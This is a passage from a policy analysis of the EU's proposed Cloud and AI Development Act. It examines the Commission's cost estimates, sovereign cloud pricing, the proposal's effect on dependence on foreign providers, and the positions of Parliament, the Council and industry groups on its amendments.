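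The Commission based its estimate for level 2 on SecNumCloud, the French certificate. French planners expected about 10% of public-sector uses to need more protection than SecNumCloud offers, and designed the certificate for a fifth to a quarter of the other 90%. That gives a range of 18% to 22.5% of all public-sector uses, which the Commission rounded to 20%. It acknowledges that the French criteria differ from those for level 2.

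The result is a forecast of decisions that 27 governments have yet to make. The numbers could turn out higher if, as RUSI's commentary suggests, governments find it politically hard to defend placing any national security work below the highest level.

### Costs and savings

The Commission expects the savings from its preferred measures to exceed their costs. The main estimates cover the ten years from 2027 to 2036:

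| Group | Costs | Savings or other gains | Main source of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre operators | €7–31 million | €8–27 billion | Data centres that open sooner |
| Cloud providers | €233–484 million | €2–5.1 billion | One audit for the whole EU |
| Public authorities, data centre measures | €106–236 million | €166–277 million | Simpler permit procedures |
| Public authorities, cloud measures | €4–18 billion | €21–61 billion | Joint purchasing, shared capacity and open-source software |

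The Commission itself would spend another €470–760 million on the cloud measures. It also expects private companies in critical sectors to spend between €486 million and €2.6 billion on adding foreign dependence to their risk assessments, although Article 31 as drafted would generally let them choose whether to do so.

The largest gain, a significant part of the €21–61 billion, comes from letting the Commission buy cloud services on behalf of many authorities at once, which has little to do with the assurance levels. The Commission assumes that such joint purchases would begin at 2% of authorities' cloud and AI spending and reach 20% after ten years, and that by then they would cut prices by 20% to 40%. Participation would be voluntary, so the saving depends on how many authorities join. Lawmakers could also adopt either joint purchasing or the sovereignty framework without the other, so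 adding the two together makes the framework look cheaper than it is.

Most of the public cost, €3–15 billion, comes from moving existing applications to another cloud provider. The Commission estimates that moving a small application costs €20,000–50,000, a medium-sized one about €200,000 and a large one €500,000. In its example, a mid-sized municipality moves 60 of its 200 systems and pays €4.7–6 million over five years. A national agency pays €7.3–8.6 million and a large ministry €16.6–18.6 million.

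The municipal example may be too pessimistic. Seven in ten of the systems the town moves need only level 1, and the Commission expects all the hyperscalers to have services that qualify for it. If the town's current supplier were recognised at that level, most of its systems could stay where they are.

The EU-wide total, however, could be too low because it counts only moves to levels 3 and 4. If no US-owned service passed the level 2 audit, authorities would also have to move activities at that level, which the Commission expects to cover twice as many uses. The Commission also assumes that nobody would be obliged to move an existing service and that many moves would happen when contracts expired anyway, but Article 30 would allow at most 12 months once an assessment required a change. The published text would also require governments to repeat their assessments every two years, whereas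 the Commission costed a four-year cycle. These differences make ECIPE's higher estimate for public budgets, €33.3 billion, more plausible.

The Commission assumes that a typical data centre project takes 32 months from planning to opening and that the measures would save 14 of them. That saving would disappear wherever the opening date depends on the wait for a grid connection, which is another reason to doubt the gains for operators.

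The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026) records that the Board, an internal body that checks impact assessments before the Commission adopts a proposal, rejected two drafts of the Act's assessment. It first called the benefit-to-cost ratios "not plausible". After a revision, it still thought that the benefits "appear to be over-estimated" and that the results appeared to be driven by assumptions the drafters admitted were arbitrary.

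A second rejection is normally final unless the responsible department obtains political guidance to continue. The Board approved a third version on 8 May 2026, less than four weeks before the Commission published the proposal. The approval allowed the proposal to proceed but was hardly an endorsement of the figures, because the Board still asked for a better discussion of whether the percentages for the four levels were representative.

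### Prices for sovereign services and the Cigref study

The US Chamber of Commerce predicted that governments would pay higher prices, and RUSI notes that sovereign services have a reputation for being expensive. The European Commission collected several comparisons:

| Comparison | Price difference |
|---|---|
| Google's sovereign cloud and an ordinary public cloud | 10–20% higher |
| Oracle's EU sovereign cloud and an ordinary public cloud | 15–30% higher |
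| Six services in Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud and in its ordinary Frankfurt region | 15% higher on average |
| Competing bids for the same level of sovereign service | From 10% lower to 12% higher |

The first three rows show the list prices American companies charge for a more protected version of their own products, so they do not show that a European provider costs more than an American one. European providers told the Commission that sovereignty should add nothing to their prices, since they already meet many of the conditions. The bids are better evidence because they come from real tenders, but the Commission saw them in confidence and nobody else can check them. These figures suggest that customers who stay with a hyperscaler will probably pay a premium, but it is uncertain whether those who leave will.

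Staying with current suppliers also has a cost. Cigref, a French association of large organisations that buy digital technology, commissioned a study of cloud and software prices from the consultancy Asterès. *Rapidly rising cloud and software costs weigh on the European economy* (2026), a summary by the Dutch technology users' association CIO Platform, reports that costs for the 54 chief information officers who took part had risen by an average of 8.7% a year over three years, or about 28% in total, and by up to 51% when contracts were renewed. The study forecasts increases of around 12% a year for the next five years, which would add another 76%.

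Asterès attributes the increases mainly to weak competition, the cost of switching suppliers and dependence on a few large companies, many of them non-European. It estimates that by 2030 the increases will cost European organisations €140 billion a year and prevent the creation of about 1.4 million jobs.

Cigref paid for the study and represents customers who would gain from lower prices. The survey may still be accurate, but 54 managers are a small sample for estimating jobs across Europe. Bills can also rise because customers use more, and the summary does not separate this from the effect of higher prices.

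The study supports the European suppliers' argument that weak competition is expensive, but it offers less support for the proposal as a remedy. If the managers, like most of Cigref's members, work for companies, the rules for public buyers would not cover most of their spending. The action against bundling that CISPE requested would address their complaint more directly, but the Commission did not include it.

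Customers of European-owned providers could also face such price increases, because Level 3 would allow those providers to run licensed American software. After the American company Broadcom bought VMware, whose software divides one physical server into several virtual ones, users reported price rises of 800% to 1,500%.

### How far the proposal would reduce dependence

The Commission wants European providers to double their market share to 30%, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. That would return them to their 2017 share. The Commission's own figures suggest that the ownership rules could contribute very little to that increase.

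The European Commission uses a forecast of €320 billion for the EU's public cloud market in 2030, "public" here meaning services that any customer can buy. It attributes about 14% of demand to the public sector. If levels 3 and 4 covered a tenth of that, the part closed to most foreign-controlled providers would be worth:

€320 billion × 14% × 10% = €4.5 billion

This is 1.4% of the whole market. If European providers won all of it, and held none of it beforehand, their share would rise from 15% to 16.4%. If governments placed twice as much work at those levels, their share would still be below 18%. The rest of the increase would have to come from customers who remained free to choose an American company. The Commission hopes that winning sensitive contracts would improve European providers' reputation with these customers, but it does not quantify the effect.

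Meyers also expects modest gains. He compares the Commission's €180 million sovereign cloud tender with at least €10.8 billion in agreements between member states and the US cloud companies. He adds that earlier national schemes mostly helped national providers, so French and German authorities, for example, might each use the new rules to buy from their own country's suppliers. Neither country's suppliers would then reach the size needed to compete with Amazon.

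In Meyers's view, a policy to make Europe safer would identify and protect the services whose loss or exposure would do most harm, while a policy to make it richer would direct demand to companies with a chance of succeeding worldwide, even in areas that pose no security risk. He thinks the proposal mostly pursues safety, because its cloud rules address only foreign access to data and the interruption of services. But he doubts it would make Europe much safer, since a foreign government could still cause enormous disruption through everything the rules leave out.

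His distinction explains why many European suppliers were disappointed. IONOS asked for an anchor customer and OVHcloud for a European preference, and both requests belong to the second kind of policy. The Commission has a reason to avoid that kind, because the WTO's procurement agreement has no exception for helping domestic companies grow. Still, a small share of the market can include the most important services. Preventing a foreign government from switching off a country's tax system would be a gain even if European providers' overall share barely changed.

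In their report for Open Future, Warso and Irion start from the ambition to use public contracts to build an open-source European alternative. They criticise the proposal for treating dependence as an information security problem. On their reading, a public activity gets a proper risk assessment only if it contributes to preserving public order. About 70% of activities would fall outside that category and stay at level 1.

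They also fear that the framework would cap the level that public buyers can demand. Suppose that a city wants level 3 for its planning archive, to depend less on one American supplier. Article 30 sets level 1 as a minimum, so the city could buy a level 3 service if one won the tender. But if the national assessment had not classed the archive as a public-order activity, a foreign-owned bidder could argue that the city had no grounds to demand level 3. The city might then have to accept less than it can insist on today.

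Warso and Irion would remove the public-order condition or at least define it broadly. Removing it would let cities ask for more but weaken the EU's best defence under trade law. A broad definition is safer, although a government would still struggle to fit a planning archive into it.

The European Commission's own impact assessment supports their criticism that level 2 leaves room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements with US hyperscalers. The Commission gives joint ventures that run American software as its main example of services that could reach level 2, and states that non-European companies could also qualify on their own if they proved there was no foreign interference. It concludes that non-European providers could still compete for 90% of the public sector's needs, which weakens CCIA Europe's claim of exclusion and strengthens CISPE's complaint about the lower levels.

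Meyers and the Commission give different impressions of how much foreign providers would lose. Meyers writes that the rules would exclude them from between 1% and 10% of government cloud contracts. The lower figure would require the Commission to admit their home countries to level 3 under Article 18. He expects the list of trusted countries to include the United States, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but the United States is unlikely to qualify under the present wording, so the figure for US companies is probably closer to 10%. Open Future considers this uncertainty dangerous because the Commission could admit a country after lawmakers had approved the Act. It asks for a public consultation before each decision and a published assessment of every condition.

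The two analyses disagree most clearly about hardware. Warso and Irion want the levels to cover critical components, because software and hardware dependencies are closely connected. Meyers notes that the proposal relaxed a hardware requirement that no European bidder had met in the Commission's own tender. Restoring it would backfire at first, because no provider would qualify for level 4 if it banned foreign chips, and authorities would then use the exemption for missing supply. Requiring providers to list their critical hardware and plan for shortages, much as level 2 does for software, would meet part of Warso and Irion's concern while still allowing providers to qualify for level 4.

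They also want an independent board of national authorities, rather than the Commission, to keep recognition consistent across the EU. The Commission negotiates trade agreements for the EU, so a US administration could threaten tariffs while the Commission was deciding a dispute over an American provider. National authorities would face pressure too, but a foreign government would have to influence many of them at the same time.

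### Whether protection would weaken European suppliers

In a RUSI commentary, research fellow Joseph Jarnecki writes that protected companies "may become uncompetitive", even if they grow. A provider that can count on hospital and ministry contracts has less reason to cut prices or improve its products. Customers who cannot switch to an American rival would bear the consequences. This is the most serious version of the US Chamber's warning about slower innovation.

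The size of the protected market limits the danger. A company that wanted to grow beyond a share of €4.5 billion would have to sell to private customers and at the lower levels, where it would compete with the hyperscalers. It would also face other European providers at levels 3 and 4, as the winners of the Commission's tender did. The risk is greater for specialised services at level 4, where an authority might find only one qualified supplier. That supplier could raise its price until the authority invoked the exemption for disproportionate cost.

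Jarnecki also reports European companies' claim that they can match American prices in like-for-like comparisons and under fair competition. He adds that the United States and China tightly control what their own public bodies may use. However, the American example is a poor precedent for an ownership rule, because FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, mainly tests security, and three products from Germany's SAP have passed it.

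American history gives more support to the case for public demand. The CIA awarded Amazon a $600 million cloud contract in 2013, and later contracts from intelligence and defence agencies gave several US companies steady income and a reason to develop very secure services. The Commission wants public buyers to do something similar for European providers. But the American contracts were large, and the companies that won them also competed for private customers worldwide. A European provider with a few level 3 contracts in one country would have neither advantage.

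Meyers worries less about complacency than about the cost of qualifying. He thinks American companies, with their experience and resources, could meet most of the rules more easily than smaller European companies, although some contracts would be closed to them. This supports CISPE's July warning that the proposal might increase dependence on US technology.

The Commission estimates that a single EU-wide audit would save €8–25 million per service, assuming that the provider sells in 5 to 15 member states. Few European providers do much business in that many. Aruba, the leading Italian provider, has almost 90% of its customers in Italy. IONOS earned 56% of its 2024 revenue in Germany, and OVHcloud earns 48% of its revenue in France. A hyperscaler that sells throughout the EU would receive the full saving at level 2 if it passed the audit. A company that sells only in Italy would pay for the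 audit and save little, unless recognition helped it enter other countries.

The analysts disagree about what the EU should do next. Warso and Irion would make using several providers the norm for public bodies and turn Article 41 into a binding "open source first" rule. That matches SUSE's main request, although Warso and Irion, unlike SUSE, have no products to sell. Meyers would focus on industries in which Europe could become indispensable to others, on deeper capital markets and on easier expansion across borders. He approves of leaving most private companies out of the rules, because forcing them to buy weaker or more expensive technology could damage their business. His argument counts against Eurosmart's proposal for banks and energy suppliers and supports CCIA Europe's objection to Article 31.

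Jarnecki accepts that dependence justifies some cost, but he foresees a dispute over defence. Critics will argue that strict levels would make Europe less secure by depriving its armed forces of the most advanced cloud and AI services. Others will answer that a weaker system may be better than one an ally can switch off. The proposal avoids part of this conflict because its criteria do not cover AI models. A defence ministry could run an American model on a European provider's machines if the developer agreed to supply a copy. If the developer offered the model only through its own cloud, the ministry would have to do without it or rely on an exemption.

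## Parliament and Council records: which industry requests were taken up

In the Parliament, a committee appoints one member as rapporteur to draft a report with amendments. Other members propose their own amendments, then the committee votes, followed by the full Parliament. In the Council, officials from the 27 governments negotiate changes until enough countries support a common position. The two institutions then settle their differences in talks that the Commission also attends, and the proposal becomes law only if both adopt the same text.

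By early December 2026, neither Parliament nor the Council was close to a final position. The Council circulated the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) to national delegations on 4 June. Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency on 1 July. Karniyevich and Fazlioglu (2026), in *The EU's proposed CADA*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, write that Ireland aimed to submit a progress report by the end of the year. Ireland's programme calls the proposal "a key pillar of the EU's approach to digital sovereignty".

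A progress report describes how far national officials have got and where they disagree, but it does not commit any government to a text. The Council needs an agreed position before it can negotiate with the Parliament. If Ireland achieves only what it planned, those negotiations will start in 2027 at the earliest, under Lithuania's presidency or a later one.

### The draft report of November 2026

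The Parliament is further along because it has a draft report. According to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (11 November 2026), members want the Act to bring more control over essential technologies and a European technology industry that can grow and compete globally. The second aim goes beyond the Commission's cloud rules, which mostly concern security.

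The Spanish version, Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026), attributes the report to the Parliament itself, which is premature because the committee can still change or replace a draft report. Agence Europe's *MEPs oust far-right from final report on technological sovereignty* describes a rare case of full replacement, from June 2025. The French far-right member Sarah Knafo had drafted a report on technological sovereignty, and four political groups from the centre-right to the Greens submitted a complete alternative as a single amendment. The industry committee adopted it by 63 votes to 5, with 10 abstentions. The vote suggests that a large majority can agree on sovereignty as a goal, but it is weaker evidence of agreement on a ban on third-country control.

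The new draft makes an important change for private companies. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that Connect Europe, which represents large European telecoms operators, welcomed the draft's direction but urged caution about extending mandatory sovereignty requirements to private critical operators. The Commission's text would generally let these companies decide whether to assess their cloud use, unless the Commission later used its power under Article 31.

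A mandatory extension would give Nextcloud and Eurosmart at least part of what they requested. It would be a defeat for CCIA Europe, which had objected in June to Article 31 applying to private companies at all. How serious a defeat would depend on what the companies had to do. A bank that only had to assess its dependence on an American cloud provider could keep that provider, but one that had to buy services at level 3 or 4, as Eurosmart proposes for essential operations, might have to move its payment system.

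The second version would make the €115 billion cost estimate promoted by CCIA more relevant. The estimate assumes the rules would apply to private companies, which looked speculative while that extension depended on a future Commission decision. Extending the rules to private companies would also be harder to defend under WTO rules than limits on public buyers.

Connect Europe's reaction suggests how the draft treats one of the main industry requests. In the table, "unconfirmed" means the draft may adopt a request in full or in part, reject it, or omit it.

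| Request | Who made it | What would satisfy it | Status in the draft report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider European services before buying from a foreign-controlled provider | CISPE | A duty in Article 30 to search the market and record the result | Unconfirmed |
| Rename or tighten levels 1 and 2 | CISPE; Gaia-X asked for clearer criteria | A rule reserving the word "sovereign" for levels 3 and 4, or stricter criteria in Annex II | Unconfirmed |
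| Close the subcontractor loophole | CISPE | A definition in Annex II that covers companies further down the supply chain | Unconfirmed |
| Audit each service and publish the results | CISPE | Clearer wording in Article 17, and publication of controls and scores | Unconfirmed |
| Extend the rules to private companies | Nextcloud, Eurosmart | Binding duties in Article 31 | Apparently adopted, at least in part |
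| Stay open to trusted partners | Bitkom, CCIA Europe | Easier conditions in Article 18, or safeguards instead of an ownership test | Unconfirmed |
| Give existing schemes a role | CISPE; Gaia-X by implication | A rule that auditors or authorities accept evidence from schemes such as the Gaia-X Label | Unconfirmed |

Lawmakers could adopt some of these requests only in part. For instance, they might clarify that auditors must check every service, but keep the results confidential. Other requests conflict with each other. Eurosmart wants to close level 3 even to providers from associated third countries, so an amendment that satisfied Bitkom on trusted partners would disappoint Eurosmart.

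### The telecoms operators' reaction

Connect Europe's members could both gain and lose if the Act's requirements were extended to the private sector. Many sell cloud services and would gain customers if banks and energy companies had to buy European ones. But telecoms networks are also critical infrastructure, so operators could face the same restrictions when they buy cloud services. In its November position paper, Connect Europe (2026) describes operators as among the most intensive and fastest-growing users of cloud and AI services, which they need to manage and automate their networks. Its caution shows that even companies the Act is meant to help may oppose an extension.

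In its paper, Connect Europe welcomes the proposal and asks for sovereignty requirements that are "ambitious but proportionate". Its main complaint about data centres is that faster permits would apply only in acceleration zones. It fears a "two-speed" system in which a few large companies with the resources to build in the zones crowd out smaller projects.

Connect Europe would rather support edge computing, which places smaller computers close to their users. For example, a factory could send camera images to a server in the local telephone exchange and get an answer sooner than from a data centre several hundred kilometres away. Operators already own many exchanges and are converting some into edge sites.

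Its requests would make these buildings eligible for help:

- A new definition of "cloud computing infrastructure" would cover edge sites as well as data centres, and would replace "data centre" in the rules on zones and strategic projects.
- The zones and strategic projects would also cover the renovation of existing data centres.
- Simpler permits, one-stop shops and predictable deadlines would apply to all data centre and edge projects in Europe.
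- The criteria for strategic projects would take account of the diversity of providers and of European control.
- Financial support would go towards turning telecoms sites into cloud and edge platforms.

The concern about large companies is reasonable, because hyperscalers could take much of the new space. But faster permits everywhere would help them too. Only the change to the criteria for strategic projects would favour European-controlled providers.

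Extending the faster procedure outside the zones would also be difficult. Authorities there would have no finished assessment of the area to rely on, so they would be more likely to miss a 12-month deadline or rush the work.

Connect Europe asks for support to be neutral between technologies and locations, but also wants edge computing prioritised over policies that concentrate capacity in zones. The second request is not neutral and would direct public money to the association's own members. EUDCA, whose members include operators of large data centres, had welcomed the zones in June.

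The two associations agree more closely on energy. Connect Europe wants predictable grid connection times and solutions to grid congestion, and stresses that a connected data centre still needs electricity at a price that lets it make a profit. The proposal would do little about grid connections or electricity prices.

### Members of the Parliament

Jörgen Warborn and Aura Salla gave their views in June, before the draft report existed. Both belong to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in the Parliament, so their opinions could matter when the committee votes.

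Warborn wanted stronger sovereignty where national security is at stake and openness to foreign investment in less sensitive areas. The Commission's text already partly does this, because it would exclude most foreign-owned providers only from levels 3 and 4. Warborn's principle could still lead to a narrower law. A hospital's patient records might count as a public-order matter without affecting national security, so an American-owned provider could compete to store them if lawmakers limited the ownership ban to national security. How the principle would apply to private critical operators is less clear. The stricter rules could cover a power grid but not a bank's customer service.

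Salla asked for a more centralised assessment of dependencies, which the proposal would leave mainly to national governments. A central assessment would make it less likely that two similar hospitals in different countries needed different levels, and would address part of CCIA Europe's complaint about fragmentation. But governments would probably resist it for defence and intelligence, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

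The centre-left Socialists and Democrats chose Nicola Zingaretti, an Italian member, to follow the proposal. The headline of Magenta (2026), *Zingaretti appointed S&D rapporteur on the European regulation on cloud computing*, suggests that he would write the draft report, but the article identifies him as a shadow rapporteur, who negotiates for a group other than the rapporteur's. Zingaretti said that the EU was defending its citizens against "the tech giants" and now had to build a European digital ecosystem. He promised to work for technological autonomy and competitiveness, which are compatible with almost any version of the four levels.

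Companies can also speak to members directly. The EPP Group's *Securing Europe's Digital and Industrial Future* (2026) announces a hearing on the proposal and the second Chips Act, with members, representatives of the EU institutions and "key industry stakeholders".

### Member states

The clearest national positions date from before June. Denmark asked in March for a law that targets critical uses rather than providers' origin. In the dispute over the EUCS cybersecurity certificate, France wanted ownership rules and the Netherlands opposed them. Governments may have changed their positions since, particularly after the US export-control directive of 12 June cut off access to two American AI models.

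Under the Council's usual voting rule, a text needs the support of at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. To block it, opponents normally need at least four countries with more than 35% of the population. Denmark and the Netherlands together have about 5%. With Germany they would have about 24%, so they would still need another large country, such as Italy. France has about 15% and could not block a weaker text without allies either.

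Germany's position could therefore be decisive, and its industry does not point clearly in one direction, as Bitkom's divided membership shows.

The French technology news site LeMagIT expects the final law to be less favourable to European suppliers than the draft. According to its *CADA Act* (2026), published on 27 November, the draft favours them despite American providers' efforts to offer customers more local control, but that advantage could disappear. This is plausible, since EUCS lost its ownership requirements during negotiations. However, the proposed ban would apply to a small share of public-sector work, whereas the EUCS requirements would have determined who could obtain the highest grade of a general certificate.

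### The Economic and Social Committee's opinion

The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other civil society groups, supports several changes that suppliers would welcome. Its opinion does not bind the Parliament or the Council.

The Committee wants European added value, the award criterion in Article 32, to have "significant weight" instead of the minor role the Commission proposed. This would please OVHcloud but make the criterion harder to reconcile with the WTO's procurement agreement. The Committee also wants the 25% objective for innovative SMEs to become a shared requirement.

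The Committee is more demanding than the industry on data centres. It would allow acceleration zones only after an assessment of their effects on health, employment, energy and water. Grid operators would have to tell applicants within six months how much connection capacity is available. This would help companies abandon sites without enough capacity early, but would not add capacity. The Committee acknowledges that faster connections cannot replace adequate power generation, and asks the Commission to check whether electricity production can keep pace with a tripling of data centre capacity.

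It also calls for funding for the Act to be secured in the EU's next long-term budget. It warns that people and institutions could gradually lose the ability to oversee AI and cloud systems or to work without them. For example, a hospital that could no longer admit patients on paper would be vulnerable to any outage, whoever owned its cloud provider.

### What a matching amendment would prove

Even when an amendment matches a company's request, the company may not have caused it. Lawmakers were interested in digital sovereignty long before the June statements. Mario Draghi had recommended a cloud and AI law in his 2024 report on EU competitiveness, and Marcelin notes that the Commission was responding to calls from the Parliament and the Council. The Parliament's industry committee had also requested a study, which found that Europe depended heavily on foreign software and cloud providers.

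Eurosmart and Nextcloud asked for the private-sector extension, but there are other possible explanations for it. The Commission had already included a power to impose duties on private companies in Article 31. A member worried about a blackout or a bank failure could also have concluded that the extension was needed without speaking to either organisation.

Wording shared by an industry request and a legislative text would be better evidence of influence, especially if it included an unusual phrase or a drafting mistake. Rapporteurs must list the organisations that gave them input, and members must publish their meetings with lobbyists. These records can show that contact took place, but a member may meet a company and reject its advice.

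Eurosmart's influence would be the easiest to trace, because it published replacement wording for 20 amendments. Gaia-X proposed no wording, so if lawmakers made the criteria "clear, auditable and consistently enforced", it would be very hard to tell whether Gaia-X had persuaded them.
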